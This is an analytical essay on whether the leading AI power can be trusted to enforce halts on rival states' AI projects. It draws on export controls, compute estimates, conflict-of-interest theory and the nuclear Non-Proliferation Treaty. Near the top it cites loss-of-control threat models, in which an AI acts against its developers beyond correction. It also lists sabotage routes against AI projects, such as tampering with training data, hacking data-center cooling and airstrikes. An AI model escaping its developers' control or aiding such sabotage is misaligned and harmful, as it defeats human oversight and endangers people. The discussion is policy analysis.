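# Conflict of interest when the leading AI power enforces halts on its rivals

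## Why the state able to enforce an AI halt is likely to be the one that gains from it

In an enforced halt, one state (the enforcer) stops or slows another state's artificial intelligence (AI) project against that state's will. It differs from a treaty, in which governments agree to bind themselves, and from a pause that a company chooses. The closest existing policy is the US control on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022. It slows Chinese projects, but the US government justified it mainly by China's military use of the chips.

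Some people want states to be able to go further, and their gravest reason is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct and does damage beyond the state that built it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, regard this as the default outcome if anyone soon builds AI far above human ability, and human extinction as its likely result. Another worry is misuse, such as a terrorist group obtaining a powerful model and asking it how to design a pathogen. AI that works exactly as its owners wish could also be dangerous. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might learn to locate or disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore argue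 in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's success would threaten other states' survival just as a rival's accident would.

An enforcer can deny a rival chips, by refusing export licenses or by requiring that chips shut down outside approved locations. It can impose sanctions that cut AI firms or whole countries off from trade and finance. It can sabotage a project, by planting insiders who tamper with the training data or by hacking a data center's cooling system. Or it can bomb the data center or the power plant that feeds it.

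### Why these means go with the lead

Few firms can make the chips that train the strongest models. Chips from the American company Nvidia account for more than 60% of the world's computing power for training and running AI systems, according to Stanford HAI (2026). One Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American data centers, and American export rules apply to that foundry because it relies on American designs and equipment.

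China's own supply of AI compute is small. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Washington's licensing decisions therefore strongly affect how much compute China has. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

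An enforcer also has to find a project before stopping it. Barnett and Scher list ways to find one, including tracking chips and data centers, checking the nearby power grid for signs of a training run, noticing when researchers stop publishing, and stealing a rival's model to test it. All of these favor a state with large intelligence services, and testing a stolen model is more useful to a state that has strong models of its own to compare it with.

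Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI systems will hack faster and more cheaply than people, greatly expanding what a military can attack, so the state with the best models is likely to have the best tools for cyber sabotage. Military reach depends less on an AI lead, since the United States had it long before it had advanced AI. But Barnett and Scher describe an extreme case in which a state uses its AI to gain an advantage so decisive that it can quash any competing project.

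A lead in AI helps a state enforce a halt on others, and enforcement widens that lead by denying rivals chips they could have used for training.

### How large the lead is

Analysts measure the lead in model capability by how many months ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), published on July 31, the analyst Chris McGuire put China six to eight months behind. He cited a joint assessment by the American and British governments, which placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. On November 27, Ahmed reported in the trade press article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach nine months.

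Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for the gap between the countries, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the period that began in January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see beforehand. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily on October 9, 2026, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small difference in scores can coexist with a lag of several months, especially on tests where all the top models score close to the maximum, but none of these sources estimates a lead of years.

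The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI reported on October 27, 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of roughly seven to one. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, April 2026) put the ratio at about ten to one, within a range of nine to twelve. Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smuggling makes all these figures uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's compute, had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

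The leader's advantage in compute can be roughly converted into time. If the leader has *R* times the compute of the trailing state, and the trailing state's stock multiplies by *g* each year, the trailing state will reach the leader's present stock in ln *R* / ln *g* years. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's stock grew at that pace, China would reach the leader's present stock in about 20 months if the ratio is seven, and about 23 months if it is ten. Nearly every estimate of the lag in capability is less than half as long.

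Several things account for the difference:

- Chinese developers learn from American models. In distillation, a developer queries another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire judges that this recovers a significant part of an expensive training process at almost no cost.
- They also use chips outside China. The White House said that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. Renting computing power abroad is generally legal for Chinese customers, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimates.
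- A country's total compute is a poor guide to its effort on frontier models, since most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs at all, in Epoch AI's judgment.
- Training methods leak. Barnett and Scher describe American firms' algorithmic secrets as poorly secured and able to cross borders readily.

The United States has strong control over what China needs to build AI, but its own AI is only slightly ahead of China's. A state in that position has the means to protect its lead and a reason to use them soon, whether or not it believes its rival's project is dangerous.

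### Two plans that begin alike

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a three-part plan for both safety and national advantage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

The first is deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The responses they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. A single rival can act if it believes the risk is unacceptable, without first proving the danger to a third party.

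The second part, non-proliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would license chip sales, track every high-end chip, and fit chips with software that checks their location. The third part, competitiveness, covers domestic chip factories, drones and the recruitment of foreign scientists.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not advocate dominance. They reject an American crash program to build superintelligence first, arguing that China would sabotage it or escalate, and they hope for slow development under multilateral supervision, with the benefits shared by negotiation. But the parts of their plan overlap on export controls, which a foreign government would watch closely. These controls appear under non-proliferation, to keep chips from terrorists, and again under competitiveness, to guarantee a nation's own access to chips. The example of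 smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state. They also list keeping the Western world "at the forefront" among the benefits of their approach. An official who refuses a license to a Chinese buyer could be acting on any part of the plan, and the buyer would be unable to tell which.

Barnett and Scher describe four possible futures, and they treat a global halt and American dominance as separate ones. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI anywhere, and eventually use them for a worldwide moratorium that may last decades. In "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to establish control over AI development everywhere. That would be hegemony, the lasting dominance of one state over the others, including the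 power to set their rules. The other two futures are continued light regulation and a standoff of mutual sabotage like the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Barnett and Scher favor the halt, and they rate the risks of war and of loss of control as low under it and high under the national project.

The destinations could hardly differ more, yet Barnett and Scher themselves point out that many measures serve both.

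| Early step | Use on the way to a global halt | Use on the way to dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Tight export controls on chips | Keeps chips where governments can monitor them | Keeps rivals' compute small |
| Better security for models and training methods | Limits the number of actors that a halt must restrain | Denies rivals a cheap way to catch up |
| Surveillance of foreign data centers and models | Reveals secret projects that would break the halt | Measures the lead and warns if it shrinks |
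| Government control of domestic AI labs | Leaves fewer developers to stop | Pools resources and speeds up the national project |

Even if Washington were sincere, outsiders might wait a long time for the American labs to stop. Building the off switch that Barnett and Scher propose would create the option to halt without committing anyone to halt now. In the meantime, foreign governments would see a state acquiring the power to stop AI projects anywhere while its own continued.

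The order in which countries halt may not help either. Barnett and Scher consider having the United States halt at home first and use the time its lead gives it to negotiate. They also say it might be easier politically to force other countries to halt first. Until the United States stopped too, forcing others to halt first would look just like a bid for dominance.

The enforcer may also change its aim, or may not yet have one. Barnett and Scher note that a national project could turn into a project to enforce a halt if its leaders came to think their strategy was too dangerous. It seems equally possible that a later government could inherit the means of enforcing a halt and use them to rule. Officials who support the same export control today may disagree about what it is for.

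American officials have openly defended chip controls as a way to stay ahead, which further weakens the controls as evidence of good faith. According to AI Frontiers, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States would seek to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing chip exports only while American data-center compute is at least ten times China's. That rule would depend on the size of the lead, not on how safe anyone's models are. This history gives Beijing a reason to suspect that a future safety halt would be a pretext, though it does not show that it would be one.

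### Other possible enforcers

The enforcer need not be the United States, or even the leader in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States and China can each deter the other, and the first branch in the paper's diagram of an American superintelligence project is whether China disables it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. A state that is behind can also disrupt the leader's supplies. China could withhold minerals that chipmakers need, and an invasion of Taiwan would cut the West off from new AI chips.

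A state that trails in AI would also gain from stopping the leader, because that would narrow the gap. It can wreck a data center or spoil a training run, but it mostly lacks the means to sustain a halt for years. That requires controlling the supply of chips and constantly monitoring where they go, and for now the leader is much better placed to do both. The leader is therefore the state most likely to have both the power to enforce a halt and something to gain from it.

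Nuclear states have faced a similar suspicion since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), under which five of them kept weapons that the other parties renounced. The suspicion arose again in the September 2026 dispute over slowing American AI while restricting China. An enforcer would claim to be acting for safety whether it wanted only safety or hegemony, so other states would need evidence beyond its statements to tell which it wanted.

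## What a conflict of interest is, and what it does not prove

Judges, doctors and auditors often have to decide matters in which they have a stake, and the rules for them rest on a fairly exact idea of a conflict of interest. *Conflict of interest as a cross-cutting problem of governance* (Peters, 2012) quotes the philosopher Michael Davis's definition, under which a person has a conflict of interest when one of their interests tends to interfere with "the proper exercise of his judgement in another's behalf". The person must be judging for someone else and must also have an interest that could distort that judgment.

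The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a conflict of interest as a relation between two interests in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article for doctors. Spevick (2003) reproduces his definition in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. The primary interest is what a judgment ought to serve, such as a patient's welfare. The secondary interest is another interest, such as money, that tends to influence the judgment unduly. A secondary interest need not be disreputable. As Peters points out, an interest is improper only when it has no reasonable connection to the decision at hand.

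In an enforced halt, the primary interest would be everyone's safety from dangerous AI. The secondary interest would be the enforcer's lead, along with the money, military strength and influence that come with it. Wanting a lead is normal for a government, but it creates a conflict of interest when the same government decides whether a competitor's project is too dangerous to continue.

The term "conflict of interest" is recent. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date the first court case that used it in roughly the modern sense to 1949. But the maxim that no one may be judge in their own cause goes back to Roman law. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, names Bonham's Case of 1610 as its leading precedent in English common law. A college of physicians had the power to fine and imprison people who practiced medicine without its license,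 and it apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Coke objected that its censors were "judges, ministers, and parties." The college's position was much like that of an AI power enforcing halts on its rivals, because unlicensed doctors could kill patients but also competed with the college's members.

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that where there is no common government, anyone may punish wrongdoers. In reply to an objection, he accepted that "self-love will make men partial to themselves and their friends", and thought civil government the proper remedy. He also held that the rulers of independent states have no common government over them. On his account, then, a state's partiality makes its enforcement likely to go wrong, with no higher government to correct it, but does not remove its right to enforce.

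In *Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison extended the maxim from individuals to groups, arguing that a group is even less fit than one person to be both judge and party. He thought landowners and manufacturers, for example, would disagree about whether to restrict foreign manufactures, and that probably neither would consider only justice and the public good. A government faces much the same question when it restricts foreign AI for safety's sake while its own AI companies stand to gain.

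### A judge nobody appointed

It is less clear whether the concept fits a state. Peters insists that a conflict of interest arises only when someone makes a decision for another person and has a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in that person's interest. When two parties want opposite things, she calls these "conflicting interests". Two rival states seem to be in that position, since nobody appointed either of them to judge AI projects for the world and each government owes its duty to its own citizens.

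Whether the enforcer should be held to a trustee's standards depends on how it justifies the halt. Under the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a state that disables a rival's project is defending itself and does not claim to judge for anyone else. A state that halts a project on the grounds that it endangers humanity claims to act for everyone, including the people of the rival country. Those people could die in the same catastrophe, but they would also lose any good the project might have done them. Because the enforcer uses their interests to justify overriding their government, it has little ground to object if they hold it to a trustee's standards.

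This is still an analogy. Peters describes a controversial trend toward extending fiduciary duties beyond the people who formally hired someone. Engineers and accountants, for example, answer to the public as well as to their clients. She warns that the more people such a duty covers, the harder it is to separate proper interests from improper ones.

If the analogy holds, the enforcer is in a worse position than a professional with a conflict of interest. In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, Davis allows an engineer to go ahead despite a conflict if the client gives informed consent and the engineer can do the work without bringing the profession into disrepute. A client who is unhappy with the conflict can find another engineer, but other states cannot replace the enforcer, and the target of an enforced halt has by definition refused consent. Davis adds that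 more information would dispel a mere appearance of wrongdoing, but an enforcer that learned of the danger by spying may be unwilling to publish what it knows.

### Conflict of interest without bad faith

The US Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* explains that a conflict of interest lies in the situation, not in anyone's behavior. Davis's example is a professor who sits on a committee that awards research money and also applies for some of it. The professor may judge competing proposals too harshly without noticing, or try so hard to be fair as to judge them too leniently. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis writes. Similarly, a government anxious not to look like a bully might wait too long to stop a rival's dangerous project.

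Experiments suggest that people more often err in their own favor. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman studied public statements and private judgments, and concluded that affiliation with an interested party easily influences judgment. They studied individuals, whereas officials in a government may check one another. But most of those officials share an interest in keeping their country's lead.

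A conflict of interest differs from bad faith, which is giving a reason one does not believe, and from hypocrisy, which is professing a standard and not keeping it. An enforcer would be a hypocrite if it declared that projects with a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe must stop and then continued one of its own at 15%. It has mixed motives if it wants both safety and to stay ahead. A government that cared only about safety would still have a conflict of interest, because its lead would depend on its decision.

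In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, over a conflict of interest. Amodei had called for slower AI development and proposed rules for the industry. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the industry should not shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. Karpf also calls the proposals potentially good ideas, so even on this account the benefit to Anthropic does not settle whether they are right.

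Davis and Johnston note that lawyers are censured for taking on a client without properly addressing a conflict of interest, not for having one. Similarly, an enforcer that is also the leading AI power could hardly avoid the conflict, but it could be at fault for doing nothing about it.

### Intention and motive

A self-interested enforcer can be right about the danger and can do good by acting on it. John Stuart Mill's distinction between intention and motive explains how. In a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, he defined the intention as what the agent wills to do and the motive as the feeling that makes the agent will it. He held that the morality of an act depends on the intention, and that the motive mainly affects what we think of the agent.

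The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón used this distinction to defend the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a humanitarian intervention. In the Carnegie Council's debate *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), he argued that a man who rescues a drowning woman because she owes him money has still done a good thing, though we may think less of him. In the article behind that debate, which has the same title (Tesón 2005), he also considers India's 1971 intervention, which stopped the genocide in Bangladesh. If India acted because it wanted hegemony in the subcontinent, other states would have reason to resist that ambition, but the intervention would still have saved the victims. Tesón adds that governments always have some self-interested motive, and that they should, because they have a duty to their own citizens.

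The distinction between motive and intention does not excuse everything. Mill gave the example of a man who saves another from drowning in order to torture him. His intention differs from an ordinary rescuer's, and the rescue is only the first step of a worse act. Tesón imagines someone who frees a slave in order to become the new master. An enforcer might likewise stop a rival from building a system that nobody can control and then build the same system itself. The wrong would go beyond its motive, because people everywhere would face the same danger from a different developer.

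Tesón's critics thought he had made the test too easy. The political theorist Terry Nardin replied that Tesón's argument was really about empire and called him a humanitarian imperialist. For Nardin, an imperial power typically exempts itself from rules it expects others to follow. Tesón accepted the label in *Of Tyrants and Empires* (2005), provided it meant using a hegemon's power to advance freedom and human rights. In the debate he said that a single superpower with some good influence was better than a world of dictatorships in which none dominated. That reply assumes the superpower is benign, which a state facing an enforced halt would have no reason to accept.

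Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, made a more practical objection in the same debate. He did not expect pure motives, but he wanted the dominant purpose of a war to be humanitarian, because purpose affects the many decisions that follow. He argued that if protecting Iraqis had been a dominant purpose, Washington would have sent enough troops to prevent the chaos after the invasion. Mill's rule leaves room for this objection, because he said that motive makes no difference to the morality of an act "when it makes no difference in the act". If a halt lasts for years, the enforcing state's motive will probably affect how it enforces the halt.

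### Where a halt leaves room for bias

The enforcer would have discretion at four points, and its lead could influence each of them.

- It decides which projects count as dangerous. It could set the limit by computing power, by what a model can do, by how well the developer guards it, or by whether the developer releases its parameters. There are safety arguments for all of these. But a rule against releasing parameters would fall mostly on Chinese models and spare the best American ones.
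- It decides where the halting threshold lies, that is, what probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify stopping a project.
- It decides whom to target. If several projects exceed the limit, it might pursue its closest competitor and leave an ally alone.
- It decides when the halt ends. A rival could fix the fault that prompted the halt, and the enforcer could always ask for more proof.

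Roth's argument about Iraq bears on this last decision. He imagined Iraqi generals overthrowing Saddam Hussein on the eve of the invasion and admitting the weapons inspectors, but remaining just as repressive. Roth was sure that the United States would not have invaded, and took this as proof that the war was not about protecting Iraqis. The enforcer would face a similar question if an AI rival became safe while remaining competitive.

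### How far a private gain moves the threshold

A small model shows what self-interest can do to the halting threshold even if the enforcer is honest. Suppose that halting a project costs *C*, chiefly in lost benefits from the AI, and that it averts a harm *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. An impartial judge compares the expected harm, *pL*, with the cost, and halts the project when

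*p* > *C* / *L*.

The enforcer makes the same comparison for its rival's project, but it also counts a private gain *G*, the value of extending its lead. It halts the rival when *pL* + *G* > *C*, which means

*p* > (*C* − *G*) / *L*.

When it considers its own project, the lead counts the other way. If halting at home would also sacrifice a lead worth *D*, the enforcer stops only when

*p* > (*C* + *D*) / *L*.

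Let *C* be 10, *L* 100, *G* 6 and *D* 20, in arbitrary units. The impartial threshold is then 10%. The enforcer's threshold is 4% for its rival and 30% for itself.

| Probability of catastrophe, equal for both projects | Impartial judge | Enforcer toward its rival | Enforcer at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Lets both continue | Lets it continue | Continues |
| 4% to 10% | Lets both continue | Halts it | Continues |
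| 10% to 30% | Halts both | Halts it | Continues |
| Above 30% | Halts both | Halts it | Halts |

Suppose each project has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Halting either project is worth 15 − 10 = 5 to an impartial judge. To the enforcer, halting the rival is worth 11 and halting itself is worth −15, so it stops the rival and continues its own project. It can truthfully say that the rival's project has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that this is too high.

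Between 4% and 10%, the enforcer stops a rival's project that an impartial judge would allow. Between 10% and 30%, it rightly stops the rival but should stop its own project too. A critic who points out the double standard in that range has a good argument for halting the enforcer, but not for letting the rival resume.

The gap between the enforcer's two thresholds is (*G* + *D*) / *L*, here 26 percentage points. It shrinks as the possible harm grows. If *L* were 1,000 and nothing else changed, the enforcer would stop its rival at 0.4% and itself at 3%. A government that agreed with Barnett and Scher that catastrophe is the default outcome would therefore stop both projects, even if it valued its lead highly. If *G* is larger than *C*, the enforcer's threshold for its rival falls below zero, and the enforcer would halt the rival's project even if it were harmless.

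The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a national lead and a catastrophe on the same scale. Several of the assumptions matter too.

The model treats the two projects as equally dangerous and the probability as known. Real governments have to estimate that probability from poor evidence, and bias may enter the estimate instead of the threshold. A government that put its rival's risk at 15% and its own at 3% would act like the enforcer in the example. If those estimates were correct, an impartial judge would agree with it. Outsiders could not tell from the halt alone whether the government was biased.

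Stopping one project leaves the danger from the other. If each project has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, halting the rival's project cuts the combined risk from about 28% to 15%.

The model also simplifies the downsides of a halt. Its enforcer counts the rival's lost benefits in full. A more selfish government would not, so its threshold for halting the rival would be even lower. Retaliation would raise that threshold, perhaps by a lot if the rival had nuclear weapons. The figure of 20 for the lead assumes that other states would catch up while the enforcer stood still. If all the leading states stopped together, the enforcer would keep much of its lead, and its threshold for halting itself would fall back toward 10%.

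### From conflict of interest to distrust

The case for distrusting an enforcer can be set out in five steps:

1. An enforcer that halts a rival for the world's safety is judging on behalf of other states.
2. It gains from halting its rival and would lose from halting itself.
3. Interests like these tend to bias judgment, even in honest people.
4. Other states cannot see enough of the evidence to correct for the bias.
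5. They should therefore not accept the enforcer's judgment on its word alone.

The first step fails if the enforcer claims only to be defending itself, but then other states have even less reason to rely on its judgment. The second is likely to hold for a leader, though not always, since a halt could provoke a war or cost its chipmakers more than the extra lead is worth. The third has the best support. The fourth varies from state to state, since an ally that shares intelligence with the enforcer may be able to check its claims when the target cannot.

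In the model, the enforcer would call for a halt on its rival whether the probability was 5% or 25%, so others could learn little from the call alone about which is true and would need other evidence. The five steps give no reason to think that the rival's project is safe or that the enforcer is lying. Anyone claiming either would need evidence about the project or about the enforcer's actual beliefs.

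Defenders of enforcement can reply that every state capable of it has interests, so requiring a disinterested enforcer would mean having no enforcer. Vermeule makes the general version of this argument about public institutions. One of his examples is an 1816 American case about whether the Supreme Court could overrule state courts on federal law. Critics feared that federal judges would be ruling on their own power. Justice Joseph Story answered that someone had to make the final decision and that anyone with that power could abuse it. Vermeule explains that without federal review, state courts would have been the final judges of their own power. Similarly, if the enforcer may not judge its rival's project, the rival will judge it, and the rival has a strong interest in continuing.

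*The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes a rule in American courts that lets a judge with a disqualifying interest hear a case if virtually every other available judge would have the same interest and nobody could otherwise hear it.

A private gain may even improve the enforcer's decision, so removing it would not always help. Vermeule observes that impartiality can reduce an institution's motivation to act, and a state with nothing to gain might leave a dangerous project alone. Suppose a state would bear the whole cost of a halt, 10 units, but cared only about the 40 units of harm that would fall on its own people. It would wait until the probability of that harm passed 10 / 40, or 25%. The private gain of 6 would lower its threshold to (10 − 6) / 40, or 10%, which is where an impartial judge would set it. This match depends on the chosen numbers, and a larger gain would lower the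 threshold too far.

This objection defeats the idea that only a disinterested state may ever enforce a halt. It does not make the enforcer's judgment more reliable, because necessity only explains why a biased judge may have to decide. Vermeule himself says one must ask whether the conflict is avoidable and then compare the biases of all the alternatives. Some enforcers would have less to gain than others, and an enforcer might recuse itself from part of the decision or leave that part to an outside judge. Vermeule also quotes Thomas Hobbes, who thought that if one party to a dispute may judge it, fairness requires that the other may too. A government that relies on necessity to halt Chinese projects would have to explain why China could not rely on it to halt American ones.

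## The unequal bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a rule that lets a few states keep a dangerous technology and forbids it to the rest. It opened for signature on July 1, 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Six of the eleven articles contain most of the bargain.

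- Article IX sorts the parties. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since.
- Under Article I, the five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them.
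- Under Article II, the other parties promise not to accept, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
- Under Article III, the non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five have no such duty, though the United States offered in 1967 to accept inspections at civilian plants.
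- Under Article IV, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and states that have the technology promise to help others use it.
- Under Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can keep their weapons because the ban in Article II applies only to the other parties, though no article explicitly gives the five that right. An AI halt could likewise contain an unstated self-exemption, meaning any feature that leaves the enforcer's own programs free to continue.

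The promises also differ in precision. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joined at the start had 180 days to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also block any amendment to the treaty, because Article VIII requires all of their votes.

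The five nuclear-weapon states gained a world with fewer nuclear rivals and gave up little they wanted to do. The other members gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, which some of them could have done, and opened their nuclear industries to inspection. In return they got the same restraint from their neighbors, access to civilian technology, and the right to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened their supreme interests. The international lawyer Richard Falk, a critic of the treaty, regards the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament pledge as the biggest inducement.

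### How the disarmament clause got in

The original American plan did not include the pledge to disarm. The draft that the United States presented in August 1965 to the Geneva committee negotiating the treaty otherwise resembled the final text, according to Hamidi's study of the committee's records, *Law as discursive resource* (2019). The American delegate, William Foster, said that Washington supported disarmament measures but that neither they nor the treaty should wait for the other.

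States allied with neither superpower pushed for a disarmament clause and got one. India also wanted a timetable but eventually settled for the vague wording. These states had some leverage because a non-proliferation treaty would have been worth little without their signatures. The United Nations yearbook for 1967 lists the balance of mutual obligations among the main issues the committee discussed that year.

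Some objections came from states that stood to benefit from the treaty. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes a note in which a French embassy complained that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the non-nuclear ones. France was one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognized, and it did not join until 1992.

Poorer countries worried about losing civilian uses as well. Engineers at the time hoped to dig canals and harbors with nuclear explosives, and Ethiopia's delegate objected to a ban that would cover these explosives. Under the compromise in Article V, the five nuclear-weapon states would keep the explosives and make the benefits available to the others at a low price that excluded research costs.

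The phrase "nuclear apartheid" also comes from these talks. According to Hamidi, India's delegate V. C. Trivedi said that countries with civilian nuclear programs could tolerate an apartheid in nuclear weapons, but not "an atomic apartheid in their economic and peaceful development." India had campaigned against apartheid in South Africa, so Trivedi's use of the word linked the treaty to racial injustice.

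### India's case against the treaty

India never signed the treaty. China had attacked it in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and India sought outside security guarantees but found none. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. Even after that, it could have joined only as a non-nuclear-weapon state because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date.

In May 1998 India carried out five more tests and declared itself a nuclear power. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, defended the decision in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), published in the American journal Foreign Affairs. He asked why India's weapons should be dangerous if those of the five recognized nuclear states made the world safer. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He added that many states without nuclear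 weapons were protected by an ally's, and that only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection.

Singh put much of the blame on the parties' decision to extend the treaty indefinitely on May 11, 1995. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether and how long to extend it. Until that decision, the non-nuclear states could threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five kept their arsenals. The indefinite extension removed that threat and, in Singh's view, made the five arsenals legitimate forever. He wrote that India could have lived with an unused nuclear option in a world that had not formally legitimized nuclear weapons.

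The non-nuclear states got something in return for their agreement. In her 2013 article *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains that a document adopted at the conference for the first time named the elimination of all nuclear weapons as the treaty's goal. Arab governments also obtained a resolution, aimed at Israel, calling on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty.

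A year later the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Singh reports that the judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Article VI mentions only pursuing them, so a government that negotiated forever could claim to comply. The opinion rejected that reading, but it was not binding, and Singh wrote that the other nuclear-weapon states all decried it.

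Critics in the region did not believe that India had tested for the sake of equality. A writer in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was more secure militarily than it had been ten years earlier and had itself called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent." The Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* quotes a spokesman for Singh's party as saying, five years before the tests, "An Indian will talk straight and walk straight when we have the bomb." Hamidi likewise finds that the apartheid charge has served states that want nuclear status for themselves. Pakistan also makes the charge while seeking recognition as a nuclear-weapon state.

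These replies concern India's motives and do not show that the treaty treats states equally. Tannenwald notes that governments with no interest in building a bomb regularly make the same complaint.

In 2008 the United States helped India get much of what it wanted without signing the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel of exporting countries founded largely in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, normally refused nuclear trade with states outside the treaty. At Washington's request it made an exception for India, which agreed to put its civilian plants under safeguards but could keep its weapons and build more. Tannenwald attributes the American interest to expected sales and a strategic partnership with India. To many non-nuclear states, the exception suggested that Washington objected to particular owners of nuclear weapons more than to the weapons themselves. Pakistan asked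 for the same terms and did not get them. Citing the exception, it then blocked talks on a treaty to ban the production of nuclear material for bombs.

Other governments tried to replace the unequal rule with an equal one. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans all its parties from possessing such weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty does not bind the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, though it adds pressure on them.

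### The failed review conference of 2026

The parties normally review the treaty every five years and try to agree on an outcome document by consensus. They last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. The conference that ended in New York on May 22, 2026 was the third in a row to fail. That had never happened before, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

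The immediate cause was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the final draft, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the document forward.

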